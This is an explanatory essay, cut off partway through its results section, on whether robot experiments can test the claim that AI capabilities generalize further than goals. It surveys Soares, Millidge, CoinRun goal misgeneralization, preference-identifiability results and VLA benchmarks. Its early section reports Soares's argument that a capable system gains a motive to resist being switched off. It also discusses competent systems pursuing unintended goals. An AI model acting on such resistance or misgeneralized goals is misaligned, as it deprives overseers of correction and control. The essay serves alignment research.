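# Can robots test whether AI capabilities generalize further than goals? Brittle motor skill as a confound

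## The thesis and the problem robots pose for it

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. This is difficult partly because developers train a neural network, on examples or by trial and error, until it behaves well, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They then deploy it in conditions that differ from those of training, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. Under such a shift, a system may lose its skill, or it may keep its skill but stop pursuing the intended goal.

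People in the field disagree about which of these tends to give out first. The generalization thesis is the claim that capabilities keep working further outside training conditions than the intended goals do. If it is right, more capable systems could be very effective in new situations at something nobody wanted. Robots look like a good place to check. A person can give a robot a definite goal in one sentence, carry it into an unfamiliar room and watch which object it goes for. But robots in unfamiliar rooms are often clumsy, and a clumsy failure may leave no sign of what the robot was going for. ("Goal" and "aim" here describe where behaviour is directed, and imply nothing about a robot's inner life.)

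### The thesis and its opposite

Most later discussion of the thesis takes up the version Nate Soares stated in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He expects that some AI system will eventually generalize so well, and so far outside its training, that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this transition a "sharp left turn" and predicts that alignment that looked sound beforehand will fail to carry over.

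Soares's main reason is that training pushes systems towards competence more strongly than towards the right goals. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and acting usefully, because they share a simple underlying logic, much as a few laws of arithmetic cover every fact about counting apples. He therefore describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", meaning that a system under enough pressure to perform moves towards general competence from almost any starting point. The system's goals are a free parameter, since nothing pulls them as strongly towards the ones its developers prefer. Competence can also undo safeguards. Being switched off gets in the way of most goals, so a system trained to let operators do this acquires a motive to stop allowing it once it reasons well about means and ends.

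Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to pass on their genes. When humans later became generally intelligent, their abilities extended to rocketry, which no ancestor had practised, but their desires did not turn into a desire to spread their genes, and they invented condoms. The analogy rests on a single case, and people training an AI, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their methods. Soares grants that this gives humans a better chance than natural selection had, though he finds the current proposals unpromising.

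A later essay written at the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, adds that mistakes in skill tend to produce evidence of themselves, which matters for robots. Suppose an AI has learned from its training data the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When it applies the rule while simulating a suspension bridge, the simulation behaves wrongly, and the AI traces the error and discards the rule. Now suppose that training has instead left the AI with a wish to make people psychologically dependent on it. The AI may notice the wish, but the wish doesn't make any calculation fail, and the AI will judge it by the values it already has. According to the essay, flaws in capability correct themselves only if they are small enough for the system to see what is going wrong.

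Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, defends the opposite claim. He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can reliably get it. Developers who train language models on human feedback use a reward model, a component that scores the main model's outputs. It works well even though it is often just a small addition to the large network that produces those outputs. Millidge also argues that data on human values is abundant because people discuss them constantly, so a network that learns to predict human writing learns those values with almost no extra training.

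Millidge also argues that an agent that cannot tell whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine. An agent that does not know how to achieve an outcome has no such safe default, because it must explore in the right way. Millidge does not regard alignment as solved. He leaves open which values developers should choose and says he does not fully understand how to instil them in the part of an agent that acts without planning. He also warns that an agent optimizing directly against a reward model can find the model's weak points.

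The two positions conflict less directly than their titles suggest, because most of Millidge's evidence concerns whether a system can recognise what people value, while Soares is talking about what a system tries to bring about. Soares anticipates the evidence from language models. He holds that his view is consistent with a model answering moral questions as well as any other kind, since knowing the answer does not make the system act on it. Millidge's point about small reward models still counts somewhat against this. If a simple function of what a network already represents is enough to score outcomes, developers may not need to add much to make the network pursue good ones. Robots give a concrete example of the gap between knowing and pursuing, since a network may distinguish the cup from the kettle while the arm it controls reaches for whatever it usually reached for in training.

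### Which systems the thesis covers

Soares predicts that capabilities will outrun alignment once they "start to generalize real well", by which he means generalizing to domains far beyond training, where a system could reshape the world as humans have and chimpanzees have not. A robot that cannot dependably pick up a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen is nowhere near that point, so his prediction does not yet apply to it and its clumsiness is not a counterexample.

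The same condition also weakens evidence for the thesis. A robot that skilfully fetched the wrong object would not confirm that a far more capable system will abandon its developers' goals. Soares says that good results on alignment measures before the turn should reassure nobody. Bad results from early systems deserve similar caution. Soares also concedes that people who doubt him now are likely to keep doubting until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already in.

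A system can also be too narrowly trained to test the thesis. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a system can keep its skill and lose its goal only if its training was diverse enough to make the skill robust. Systems trained in narrow conditions tend to memorize sequences of actions that happen to work there. When the conditions change, the sequences fail, and the system has no remaining skill to direct at a wrong goal. This may well be true of some robots, particularly those that learned a handful of tasks in one or two scenes.

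A broad range of systems falls between memorization and the mastery that Soares has in mind. Their skills survive modest changes, such as a different table or an object in a new spot, and the best of today's robots plausibly belong among them for at least some movements. Researchers can use such systems to test whether behaviour follows the intended goal or something that always accompanied it in training, when a shift separates the two. The answer bears on the mechanism behind the thesis, the idea that training leaves the goal underdetermined, but only weakly on the sharp left turn. A researcher who wants to use a robot for this purpose has to establish first that its skill survives the shift in question.

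### Two kinds of failure in a video game

Langosco and colleagues defined the distinction between failing skill and failing goals, then studied it experimentally. In a capability failure (they write "capability generalization failure"), a system no longer does anything sensible under a distribution shift. In goal misgeneralization, it continues to act capably but appears to optimize something other than the intended objective. They regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous because an incompetent system causes accidents, whereas a competent system with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

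Their formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. On one explanation the system is an agent, which acts so as to obtain some reward R. On the other it is a "device", which simply executes a fixed rule d and optimizes nothing. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or the possible rules:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R), summed over rewards R

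P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d), summed over rules d

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new environment while P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device) on average. An observer can then infer the goal, because the probability of a reward R given the trajectory is proportional to P(τ | R) P(R). Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities explicitly only in a small grid world. For their larger experiments, they required only that a plausible substitute goal account for what the system did.

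The best known of those experiments uses CoinRun, a simple arcade-style game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, its only reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. During training, the researchers always placed the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and skilfully reached the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had worked as well in training as moving to the coin. The researchers also considered whether it was heading for the tall wall, but follow-up tests favoured "move right".

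A different change to the same game would cause a capability failure. If the picture's contrast were altered so much that the agent could no longer make out the obstacles, it would die at the first one, and an observer would learn nothing about whether it was after the coin or the right-hand edge. This agent and the one that met the moved coin both score zero. The latter is informative only because it could still navigate the level.

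Two further results complicate the experiment's support for the thesis. When the researchers put the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often at test time, and more variety helped further. A small amount of the right data therefore strongly affected which goal the agent learned. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it less often, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so the intended goal had some effect on its behaviour.

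The design works because moving a coin changes the cues to the goal but hardly changes the problem of running and jumping. For a robot, a new kitchen changes the cues that might indicate what to reach for, but it also changes the light, the height of the counter and the shape of the cup, all of which affect whether the robot can carry out the movement.

### Where a robot's goal comes from

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers commonly start with a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text, then train it further on demonstrations. To record a demonstration, a person steers a robot arm through a task by remote control while a computer saves the camera images and the movements. Each recording is labeled with a short instruction, such as "put the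 bowl on the plate." For each moment in a recording, the training procedure gives the network the image and the instruction, then adjusts the network so that the movement it produces is closer to the one the person made. After training, the network controls the robot without the person, repeatedly taking in an image and producing a short stretch of movement. Some developers add a stage of trial and error with rewards, but the training is mainly imitation.

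In the imitation stage, no developer writes down a goal and nothing scores whether the bowl reached the plate. A VLA's goal comes from the instruction it receives and from what the demonstrations have taught it to do in scenes that look a certain way, and these two can conflict. If every demonstration at a blue counter shows the arm picking up the cup, the blue counter predicts the movement as well as the word "cup" does, so imitating the recordings doesn't train the network to rely on the word. The instruction corresponds to the coin in CoinRun, and the counter to the right-hand edge.

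The comparison with CoinRun needs one adjustment because imitating demonstrations is supervised learning, in which a system learns to reproduce correct examples. Langosco and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because there they could tie capabilities roughly to an understanding of how the environment works and goals to the reward function. They note that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning. To apply their definition to a VLA, a researcher has to treat the instructed task as the intended reward and infer the robot's actual target from its movements.

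Imitation also challenges the argument that skills repair themselves. When an arm drifts slightly from the demonstrated path, the robot's camera produces an image unlike any in the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be worse and the error grows. A VLA can recover if its demonstrations include recoveries, or if another part of the system detects the problem and starts a new attempt, but imitation alone guarantees neither. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a clever system would catch and fix this kind of flaw, but in a robot without either safeguard, the flaw may end the trial.

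Researchers do much of their VLA testing in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for training and testing robot policies (a policy is the rule, here a network, that determines what a robot does given what it sees). The tasks are short household jobs, such as moving a bowl or opening a drawer. Each comes with a written instruction and a set of demonstrations, and the simulator checks whether the objects ended up where they should. The standard test uses the same tasks and scenes as the demonstrations, with small differences in starting positions. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy handles distribution shift. It also doesn't establish that the robot follows the instruction, because when a scene always appears with the same task, the robot can identify the task from the scene alone.

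### The cup on the floor

Suppose a robot reliably fetches cups in the kitchens where its developers recorded its training demonstrations. A tester brings it to a new kitchen and tells it to fetch the cup from the counter. The arm swings out, but the gripper clips the cup and knocks it to the floor, and the tester records a failure.

The robot may have been reaching for the cup and misjudged the distance in the unfamiliar light. In that case its goal was right, but its motor skill, the ability to carry out a movement such as reaching or grasping, failed. Or it may have been reaching for the kettle behind the cup, because most demonstrations at counters like this one ended at a kettle. It would then have done the wrong thing even with a steadier arm. Possibly it had no target object, and the look of the counter triggered a movement it had memorized elsewhere. The cup lands on the floor in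 all three cases, so they receive the same score.

A proponent of Millidge's view might count the trial as a failure of skill with the goal intact, while a proponent of the thesis might suspect that the robot had a wrong goal but failed before showing it. The score supports neither interpretation. A thousand more trials with the same result would establish that the robot does badly in new kitchens, but not whether a more dexterous version would bring the cup or the kettle. The video of the attempt may help a little. It is better evidence of the robot's target if the cup slipped as the fingers were closing around its handle than if the arm swept across the whole counter. This evidence is only probabilistic, and its strength depends on how far the movement got.

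## What a motor failure hides, and what it cannot hide

To fetch a cup, a robot has to go for the cup and then carry out the movement. Its success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(right target) × P(execution | right target)

P(right target) is the share of trials in which the robot's behaviour is directed at the requested object, and P(execution | right target) is the share of those trials that it completes. Their product is the success rate. Suppose both are 95% in the robot's training kitchens, so it succeeds about 90% of the time, but its success rate drops to 45% in a new kitchen. The robot may still go for the right object in 95% of trials but complete only 47% of those attempts, or it may go for the right object in only 47% of trials and complete 95% of them. The same score can result from worse motor skill, from going for the right object less often, or from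 a mixture of the two. The score alone shows only that the robot went for the right object in at least 45% of trials.

For this reason, *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, scores object selection separately from task completion. It treats the selection scores as behavioural evidence of a choice, not as a direct measure of an intention.

Execution also depends on more than motor skill. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects in LIBERO scenes and counted a "reach" when the gripper first closed on the requested object. When they moved the target less than 20 cm, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, reached it in every trial but completed only 47.5% of the tasks. When they then changed how strongly the instruction and the image influenced each movement, without retraining the network, it still reached every target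 and completed 85% of the tasks. So the network already had the skill for many of the tasks it had been failing.

The first grasp can also understate how often the robot pursues the right target. When targets were moved 20 to 30 cm, π0.5 first closed its gripper in the right place in 55% of trials but completed the task in 57.5%, presumably because it sometimes recovered from a wrong first grasp. Dividing the completion rate by the first-grasp rate would give an execution rate above 100%, so the formula works only if every success is counted as a trial with the right target.

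### A hundred trials in a new kitchen

In an invented example, a tester asks a robot for a cup in 100 trials in a new kitchen. In 70 trials, the robot fails before its target is clear. It goes to the cup in 21 and to a kettle in 9. The tester still has to work out how often the robot was directed at the wrong object.

The wrong-target rate is 9% of all trials, but 30% of the 30 revealed trials. Neither figure establishes the true rate, which could be anywhere from 9%, if all 70 unrevealed trials were clumsy attempts at the cup, to 79%, if they were all clumsy attempts at the kettle. In general, if w of n trials reveal a wrong target and u reveal no target, the wrong-target rate is between w/n and (w + u)/n. The width of that range is u/n, the unrevealed share, so even running 10,000 trials would not narrow it if the proportions stayed the same.

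A tester can narrow this range by identifying the target earlier in the movement. *NI-ACT* (2026), which describes a robot that picks up cubes according to signals recorded from animals' brains, sorts trials by whether the robot lifted the intended cube, another cube or none. It also records which cube was nearest the hand when the gripper closed, so a trial with no lift may still reveal a target. If a similar measure identified the target as the cup in 40 of the 70 failures above and as the kettle in 10, the range would shrink to between 19% and 39%.

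Some trials would remain unrevealed under almost any measure. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a test of common sense in robots that handle objects, separates a "grasping failure", in which the robot touches the correct object but fails to grasp it, from "no grasp attempt", in which the gripper never touches anything graspable. A grasping failure gives evidence about the robot's aim, but a trial with no grasp attempt usually has to stay in the unrevealed group, unless the arm's path was unusually clear.

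It is tempting to settle on the 30%, since it at least comes from trials where the tester could see the target. But that estimate assumes the robot is equally likely to reveal its target whichever object it goes for. Familiar objects are often easier to grasp, and in a test of the generalization thesis the wrong object is typically the familiar one, because training is what would have drawn the robot to it. Each row of this table would produce exactly the 21 cup trials and 9 kettle trials of the example:

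| Assumption | Chance of revealing the target when going for the cup | Chance when going for the kettle | Trials directed at the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally easy | 30% | 30% | 30 of 100 |
| Kettle much easier | 23% | 90% | 10 of 100 |
| Kettle much harder | 70% | 13% | 70 of 100 |

The odds of a wrong target among revealed trials equal the true odds multiplied by a ratio: the chance that a trial reveals its target when the target is wrong, divided by the chance when it is right. If the robot handles kettles well and cups badly, its clumsy attempts at cups drop out of the count, and the revealed trials overstate its preference for kettles, the wrong object. If kettles are harder for it to handle, the revealed trials understate that preference. Testers have measured such differences in skill in some robots, and they can be estimated by placing each object alone in the new kitchen.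 The estimate is approximate because removing the other object changes the scene.

### Why competence has to be assumed

So far the example has assumed that a tester who sees enough of a movement can infer its target. Even that inference depends on an assumption about the robot's competence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inferring people's preferences from their behavior, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

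They describe a policy π as the result of a reward R, which represents what the subject wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the subject's skill and mistakes. A pair explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner makes the pair explain the policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given.

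When the robot knocks the cup to the floor, one pair combines a wish to fetch the cup with poor judgement of distance, while another combines a wish to have cups on the floor with perfect skill. Watching for longer would not decide between them, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the policy does in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. One trivial pair has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. A program for either pair is only slightly longer than a program for the policy itself. Any pair that fits must also generate the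 policy, so no pair can be much simpler than these.

Every sensible explanation of a robot's behavior has an alternative of about the same length, in which the reward is reversed and the planner minimizes it. Judged by length, the explanation that a robot wants cups and fetches them competently is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to avoid cups and consistently does the opposite.

The result depends on using a programming language in which these operations are short. The further claim that sensible accounts of human behaviour are more complex than the trivial ones is argued from psychology rather than proved. But the practical lesson also applies to robots. An observer has to assume something about what the robot is likely to want or how competent it is, because watching its behaviour cannot supply that information. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions".

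For a robot in its training kitchen, such assumptions are easy to defend. Its developers know what the demonstrations showed, and nobody seriously suspects it of perverse incompetence. But a new kitchen changes the robot's competence, so an assumption that was sound in the training kitchen may fail there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of a subject's behaviour produced large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Measuring the robot's skill in the new kitchen is therefore worthwhile, though it cannot remove the need for assumptions altogether.

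### Telling an agent from a device

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization builds in an assumption of this kind. Its distinction between agents and devices comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which models both in a small grid world with four coloured balloons. The agent takes a best available step towards its balloon with some fixed probability and otherwise slips. The device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move.

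The comparison tolerates a lot of clumsiness. One trajectory took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet it was almost 100,000 times as probable under the agent model as under the device model. The comparison clearly classified running in circles and turning at walls as device behaviour. It classified 100 random steps the same way, but less decisively, with a 92% probability of a device.

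A clumsy robot can therefore reveal its target if it keeps trying to reach it. For example, it might miss the cup, back off and try again from another side. A failure hides the target when it ends the trial early or leaves the robot's behaviour with no consistent direction. Many failed grasps end the trial early because the object falls over or rolls out of reach.

Robot arms also make systematic errors, which Orseau and colleagues' model does not describe well because its agent slips at random. An arm that misjudges depth in unfamiliar light, for example, will misjudge it the same way each time. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that systematic errors mislead observers whose methods assume random ones. If an arm always closes three centimetres to the left of the cup, such an observer might conclude that it was aiming for the empty spot.

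Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a policy that had memorized a route through a maze. When they moved its starting point, the policy got stuck, and they calculated about a 7% probability that it was an agent. A policy that travelled reliably to the goal's old location scored over 99.9%. The 7% means that the stuck policy's trajectory is poor evidence that it wanted anything, not that it would have wanted the right thing if it had been able to move.

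Two other definitions are stricter. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and otherwise classes the case as a capability failure. It provisionally counts a system as capable if a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. A robot that neatly picks up the kettle but could not have picked up the cup would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition. It would meet this one only if a few more demonstrations would have taught it to handle cups.

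*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires the system to be "robustly capable" with respect to the wrong goal in the new conditions. This means that it acts optimally for that goal under every shift considered. No real robot literally meets this requirement.

All these definitions require some kind of competence, so a robot that cannot do anything competently in a new scene cannot show goal misgeneralization there. If a tester finds none in such a robot, that result follows from the definitions and is not evidence about the robot's goals.

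### Why a skilled mistake is better evidence than a clumsy failure

If a robot skilfully completes the wrong task, that is therefore evidence that its behaviour was directed at the wrong target. But we learn almost nothing about a clumsy robot's goals from the fact that it never completes the wrong task, since it may lack the skill to do so.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Let w be the share of trials in which the robot goes for the wrong object, and c the chance that it completes whatever it started. The probability of a wrong-task completion is w × c. Such a completion is ten times as likely if w is 50% as it is if w is 5%. Because c cancels out, this ratio is in principle the same for a clumsy robot as for a skilled one.

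A trial in which the robot doesn't complete a wrong task favours the 5% hypothesis, but how strongly depends on the robot's skill. Each such trial favours that hypothesis by about 1.7 to 1 if the robot completes 90% of what it starts, but by only about 1.01 to 1 if it completes 2%. Two such trials at the 90% completion rate would therefore shift the odds more than a hundred at the 2% rate.

The calculation, however, treats every apparent completion as genuine. A flailing arm sometimes brushes against the kettle, and a tester using a generous scoring rule might record this as a choice. Suppose such accidents occur in 1% of trials. For the robot that completes 90% of what it starts, an apparent choice of the wrong object still favours the 50% hypothesis by about 8 to 1. For the robot that completes 2%, the ratio drops below 2 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 without accidents, because accidents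 are about as common as real completions. The asymmetry holds for a clumsy robot only if the tester's standard for a completed task is strict enough to make accidents very rare.

Published measures differ a good deal in how much the robot must do for a trial to count. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports a "grounding rate", which counts trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the robot completes the task. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports a contact rate, which counts even a very slight touch at any point in the trial, and a success rate, which requires the robot to grasp the object, lift it off the table and hold it stably. Counting touches reveals the target in more trials, but an arm can touch an object by accident. An accidental lift and stable hold seems much less likely.

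A tester can also estimate how often accidents happen, as Langosco and colleagues did with their invisible coin. Zhang and colleagues handled a related problem by discarding ambiguous trials. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials by their looser count. In some of these, the object had landed where the robot had learned to reach for something else, so an old habit could have made the gripper close on the right object even if the robot wasn't aiming for it. Excluding those trials, almost a third of the apparent successes, left 29.

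### Three ways to reach the wrong object

When a robot completes the wrong task, the tester can see that it ended up at the wrong object, but not why. The robot may have learned a goal that differs from the intended one, such as fetching kettles. It may be replaying a movement from its demonstrations that happens to end where the kettle is. Or the instruction may have no effect on what it does.

A robot that is deaf to requests may have learned a goal or may be replaying a movement, because deafness concerns what selects the behaviour, not how the robot carries it out. To help separate these possibilities, a tester can move the object the robot has been going for, and can change the request while leaving the scene alone.

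| | Robot follows the object when it moves | Robot returns to the object's old place |
|---|---|---|
| **Request changes what it does** | The words select an object, perhaps the wrong one | The words select a stored movement |
| **Request makes no difference** | A fixed attraction to one object | The scene triggers a stored movement |

Only the middle column of the table describes a learned goal in a substantial sense, because there the robot adjusts its movements to reach the same thing in a new place. A robot that returns to the old place looks more like what Orseau and colleagues call a device.

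Zhou, Xu and colleagues observed both replay and deafness in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025). They replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, then asked a robot policy to put the dressing in a basket. The policy picked up the soup. When they removed the object altogether, the arm made the grasping motion in empty air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm followed nearly the same path as before and picked up the dressing.

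Grasping the air is hard to explain as a preference for any object. The test with random letters is less conclusive about whether a robot ignores instructions, because one that falls back on its usual task when given gibberish might still respond to a meaningful request.

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs with both of the changes in the table. When they moved the requested object, five of the models went almost exclusively to its old location, and π0.5 usually did too. This showed that the models were returning to a learned location, but not whether the scene or the instruction determined that location. The researchers then kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location for the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training. These three models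 used the request to recall a location rather than to find the object.

Even this design cannot fully explain an individual trial, because a single network can contain competing tendencies. Zhang and colleagues separately cut two routes by which the instruction influences π0.5's movements. When they stopped the instruction from affecting how the network processed the image, reaches to the moved object fell from 29 of 200 to none. When they instead cut the direct route from the instruction to the movement, reaches to the object rose to 64. The first route guided the arm to the object, and the second pulled it back to the old place. An observer who saw only the arm return there could not have told that the network was also using the object's new location.

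*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar mixture. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, a fine-tuned π0.5 could instead put a bowl there, grasping it cleanly and following a path similar to its demonstrations. The model responded to both words and images but did not combine them to choose the right task.

This example shows that a clean grasp is limited evidence of a learned goal. If the scene has hardly changed, the robot may complete the wrong task by repeating a memorized movement, without the flexible competence that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires. The evidence is much stronger if the tester also moves the wrong object, or blocks the usual path to it, and the robot still reaches it. The same trial shows both that the skill survived the shift and what it was directed at.

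### What "further" could mean

Suppose a tester has solved all these problems and knows how often a robot went for the right object and how often it could carry out the movement. To say whether the robot's goal or its motor skill generalized *further*, the tester still needs a common scale, and there isn't an obvious one.

The same percentage drop can reflect different losses in target selection and grasping. A robot choosing at random between two objects would pick the right one half the time, so a drop in target selection from 95% to 50% would mean that the request no longer influences its choice. The same drop in grasping would still leave considerable skill, because random movements almost never grasp a cup. A tester can correct for guessing, but the result still depends on how many objects are on the counter and how strongly the robot tends to choose the wrong ones.

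The size of the shift is no better as a scale, because each shift affects skills and goals differently. Dimming the lights may make a robot misjudge distances even though it can still tell which object is the cup. Rewording the request may change what the robot goes for without making the grasp any harder. Goals will therefore seem to generalize further if the tester mostly dims lights, and skills will if the tester mostly rewords requests. Averaging over many shifts doesn't solve this, because the tester still has to choose how to weight them. *ManipScope*, for instance, reports one success rate that gives six families of tasks equal weight and another that gives every trial equal weight. Both are reasonable, but a robot that does best on the family with the most trials will score higher on the second.

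Distance seems more promising, since a tester can move an object different distances and measure both aim and execution at each one. Zhang and colleagues' results show that the comparison can change direction as distance grows. When the target was less than 20 cm from its training position, π0.5 always closed its gripper on the target first but completed fewer than half the tasks, so aim appeared to hold up better than execution. Beyond 30 cm, it reached only 24% of targets and completed 6% of tasks, so most trials failed before its grasp of the requested object could be tested.

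The good aim at short distances is also doubtful. π0-FAST reached 80% of the targets within 20 cm and 3% of those beyond 30 cm, but the part of the network that handles an object's name did not reliably track the object when it moved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot may head for the familiar place and then use its camera to correct towards whatever is nearby. If the object had moved only a short distance, this would look like good aim.

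Moving an object also doesn't test both abilities equally. Recognizing a bowl 30 cm from its usual position might be trivial for a network that has seen millions of photographs, while the arm has to make a movement that none of its demonstrations contained. But when Zhang and colleagues adjusted π0.5 and gave it the true direction of the target, it reached 81% of targets displaced by more than 30 cm. Much of the apparent limit on the arm's range therefore came from the network sending it to the wrong place.

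A robot experiment can still support a narrower comparison. For a given shift, a tester can measure how often the robot kept the skill but lost the target, and how often it kept the target but lost the skill. Both rates depend on what counts as keeping the skill or the target, so the tester has to set those standards before running the trials. The result would apply only to that robot and that kind of shift. Extending it to the thesis as Soares states it would require some reason to think that moving a bowl disrupts skills and goals in the same proportions as the shifts a far more capable system would meet.

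## Experiments with new objects and scenes, where execution fails more often than aim

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured aim and execution separately while changing the robot's objects and scenes. Their test suite, INT-ACT, contains 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm must put one object on or in another, such as a carrot on a plate. Four tasks come from an existing benchmark, and the rest are variations on those four. In some, the arm must move an object that never appears in its training demonstrations, put a familiar object in an odd place, or find a familiar object among clutter. Some instructions give a hint instead of the object's name, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for the carrot.

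The researchers ran each model three times on each of a task's 24 starting arrangements, for 72 trials per model on each task. In every trial they recorded whether the gripper came within 5 cm of the object it was supposed to move, whether it grasped that object, and whether the robot completed the task. They call the first measure "intention", but "approach" is a more accurate name because it records only where the gripper went.

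The researchers tested two versions of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. For one, they fine-tuned the released model, training it further on demonstrations from the robot arm. For the other, they started from a general image-and-text network and used no robot data beyond those demonstrations. They also tested two more VLAs, SpatialVLA and Magma, and two sizes of Octo, a robot model that does not build on an image-and-text network.

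### Aim and success across the tasks

The fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in most trials but finished the task in far fewer. The last column of this table divides its success rate by its approach rate:

| Tasks | Approached the object | Grasped it | Succeeded | Succeeded, given an approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% | 48% |
| New object to move | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% | 53% |
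| New destination | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% | 24% |
| Both new | 84.7% | 56.9% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Familiar objects, unusual pairing | 93.4% | 61.1% | 39.6% | 42% |
| Clutter | 82.9% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 30% |
| Hint instead of a name | 89.5% | 45.4% | 26.4% | 29% |
| Hint and clutter | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% | 27% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that VLAs get a general idea of what to do from their image-and-text networks but often cannot do it, especially under distribution shift. They call this the "intention-action gap".

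The gap between the approach rate and the success rate is, by itself, weak evidence that skill failed to generalize. A robot can succeed only if it approaches the right object, so the success rate will almost always be lower. The gap also existed before the researchers changed anything. On the original tasks, π0 approached the right object in 99.0% of trials but still failed more than half of them. Much of the gap is therefore ordinary incompetence, and if skill failed to generalize, the gap would have to widen under the new conditions.

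With new objects to move, the gap narrowed from 51 percentage points to 45, and success rose by 1.7 points. Each of these two groups contains 288 trials, so a rise that small could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. With new destinations, the gap widened to 76 points.

However, the original tasks are an imperfect baseline. The demonstrations show a real arm, while the tests use a simulated one, so distribution shift may cause some failures even on the original tasks.

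### Comparing each task with its closest original

The rows of the table also contain different tasks. The four originals range from putting an eggplant in a basket, which π0 did in 82% of trials, to stacking cubes, which it did in 26%. The tasks with a new object to move all end at a plate. A fairer comparison sets each altered task beside its closest unaltered version, as Fang and colleagues do in their detailed results. Averaging those pairs for the fine-tuned π0 gives the following changes:

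| Change | Approached the object | Grasped it | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object replaces the carrot | 100% → 94% | 61% → 64% | 36% → 49% |
| New destination for the carrot or eggplant | 100% → 100% | 70% → 63% | 48% → 21% |
| Clutter added (five of six tasks) | 99% → 99% | 71% → 73% | 44% → 30% |
| Clutter added to tasks with a hint | 87% → 39% | 30% → 17% | 21% → 11% |

(The success rate for new destinations is lower here than in the first table, whose average appears to include an extra task with a new object as well.)

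When a new object replaced the carrot, π0 approached it slightly less often but succeeded more often, the reverse of what the intention-action gap would predict. Fang and colleagues observe that success depended more on which object the robot was handling than on whether the object was new. The fine-tuning demonstrations did not include a coke can, yet π0 grasped one in 90% of trials, compared with 61% for the familiar carrot. Shape can matter a great deal. When π0 had to put a small plate on a cube, it approached the plate in 89% of trials, grasped it in 14% and never completed the task, but it put the cube on a plate in 75% of trials. The objects may not be entirely new to π0 either, since outsiders cannot check all the data its developers used before release.

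The tests with new destinations support the authors' reading much better, because the approach rate stayed at 100% while success more than halved. But the robot was still picking up a carrot or an eggplant, so the approach rate measures a part of the task that the researchers hadn't changed. Most of the loss came after the grasp, when the robot had to carry the object to a keyboard, a wheel or a ramekin. INT-ACT has no measure of aim for this part of the movement. The robot may have headed for the keyboard and let go badly, or it may have carried the carrot to where a plate would usually be. In either case, the trial counts as a correct intention followed by a failure.

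The same difficulty affects the tasks with added clutter. The robot grasped the right object about as often as before, and the drop in success again came during placement. Some of the added objects may also have been in the robot's way.

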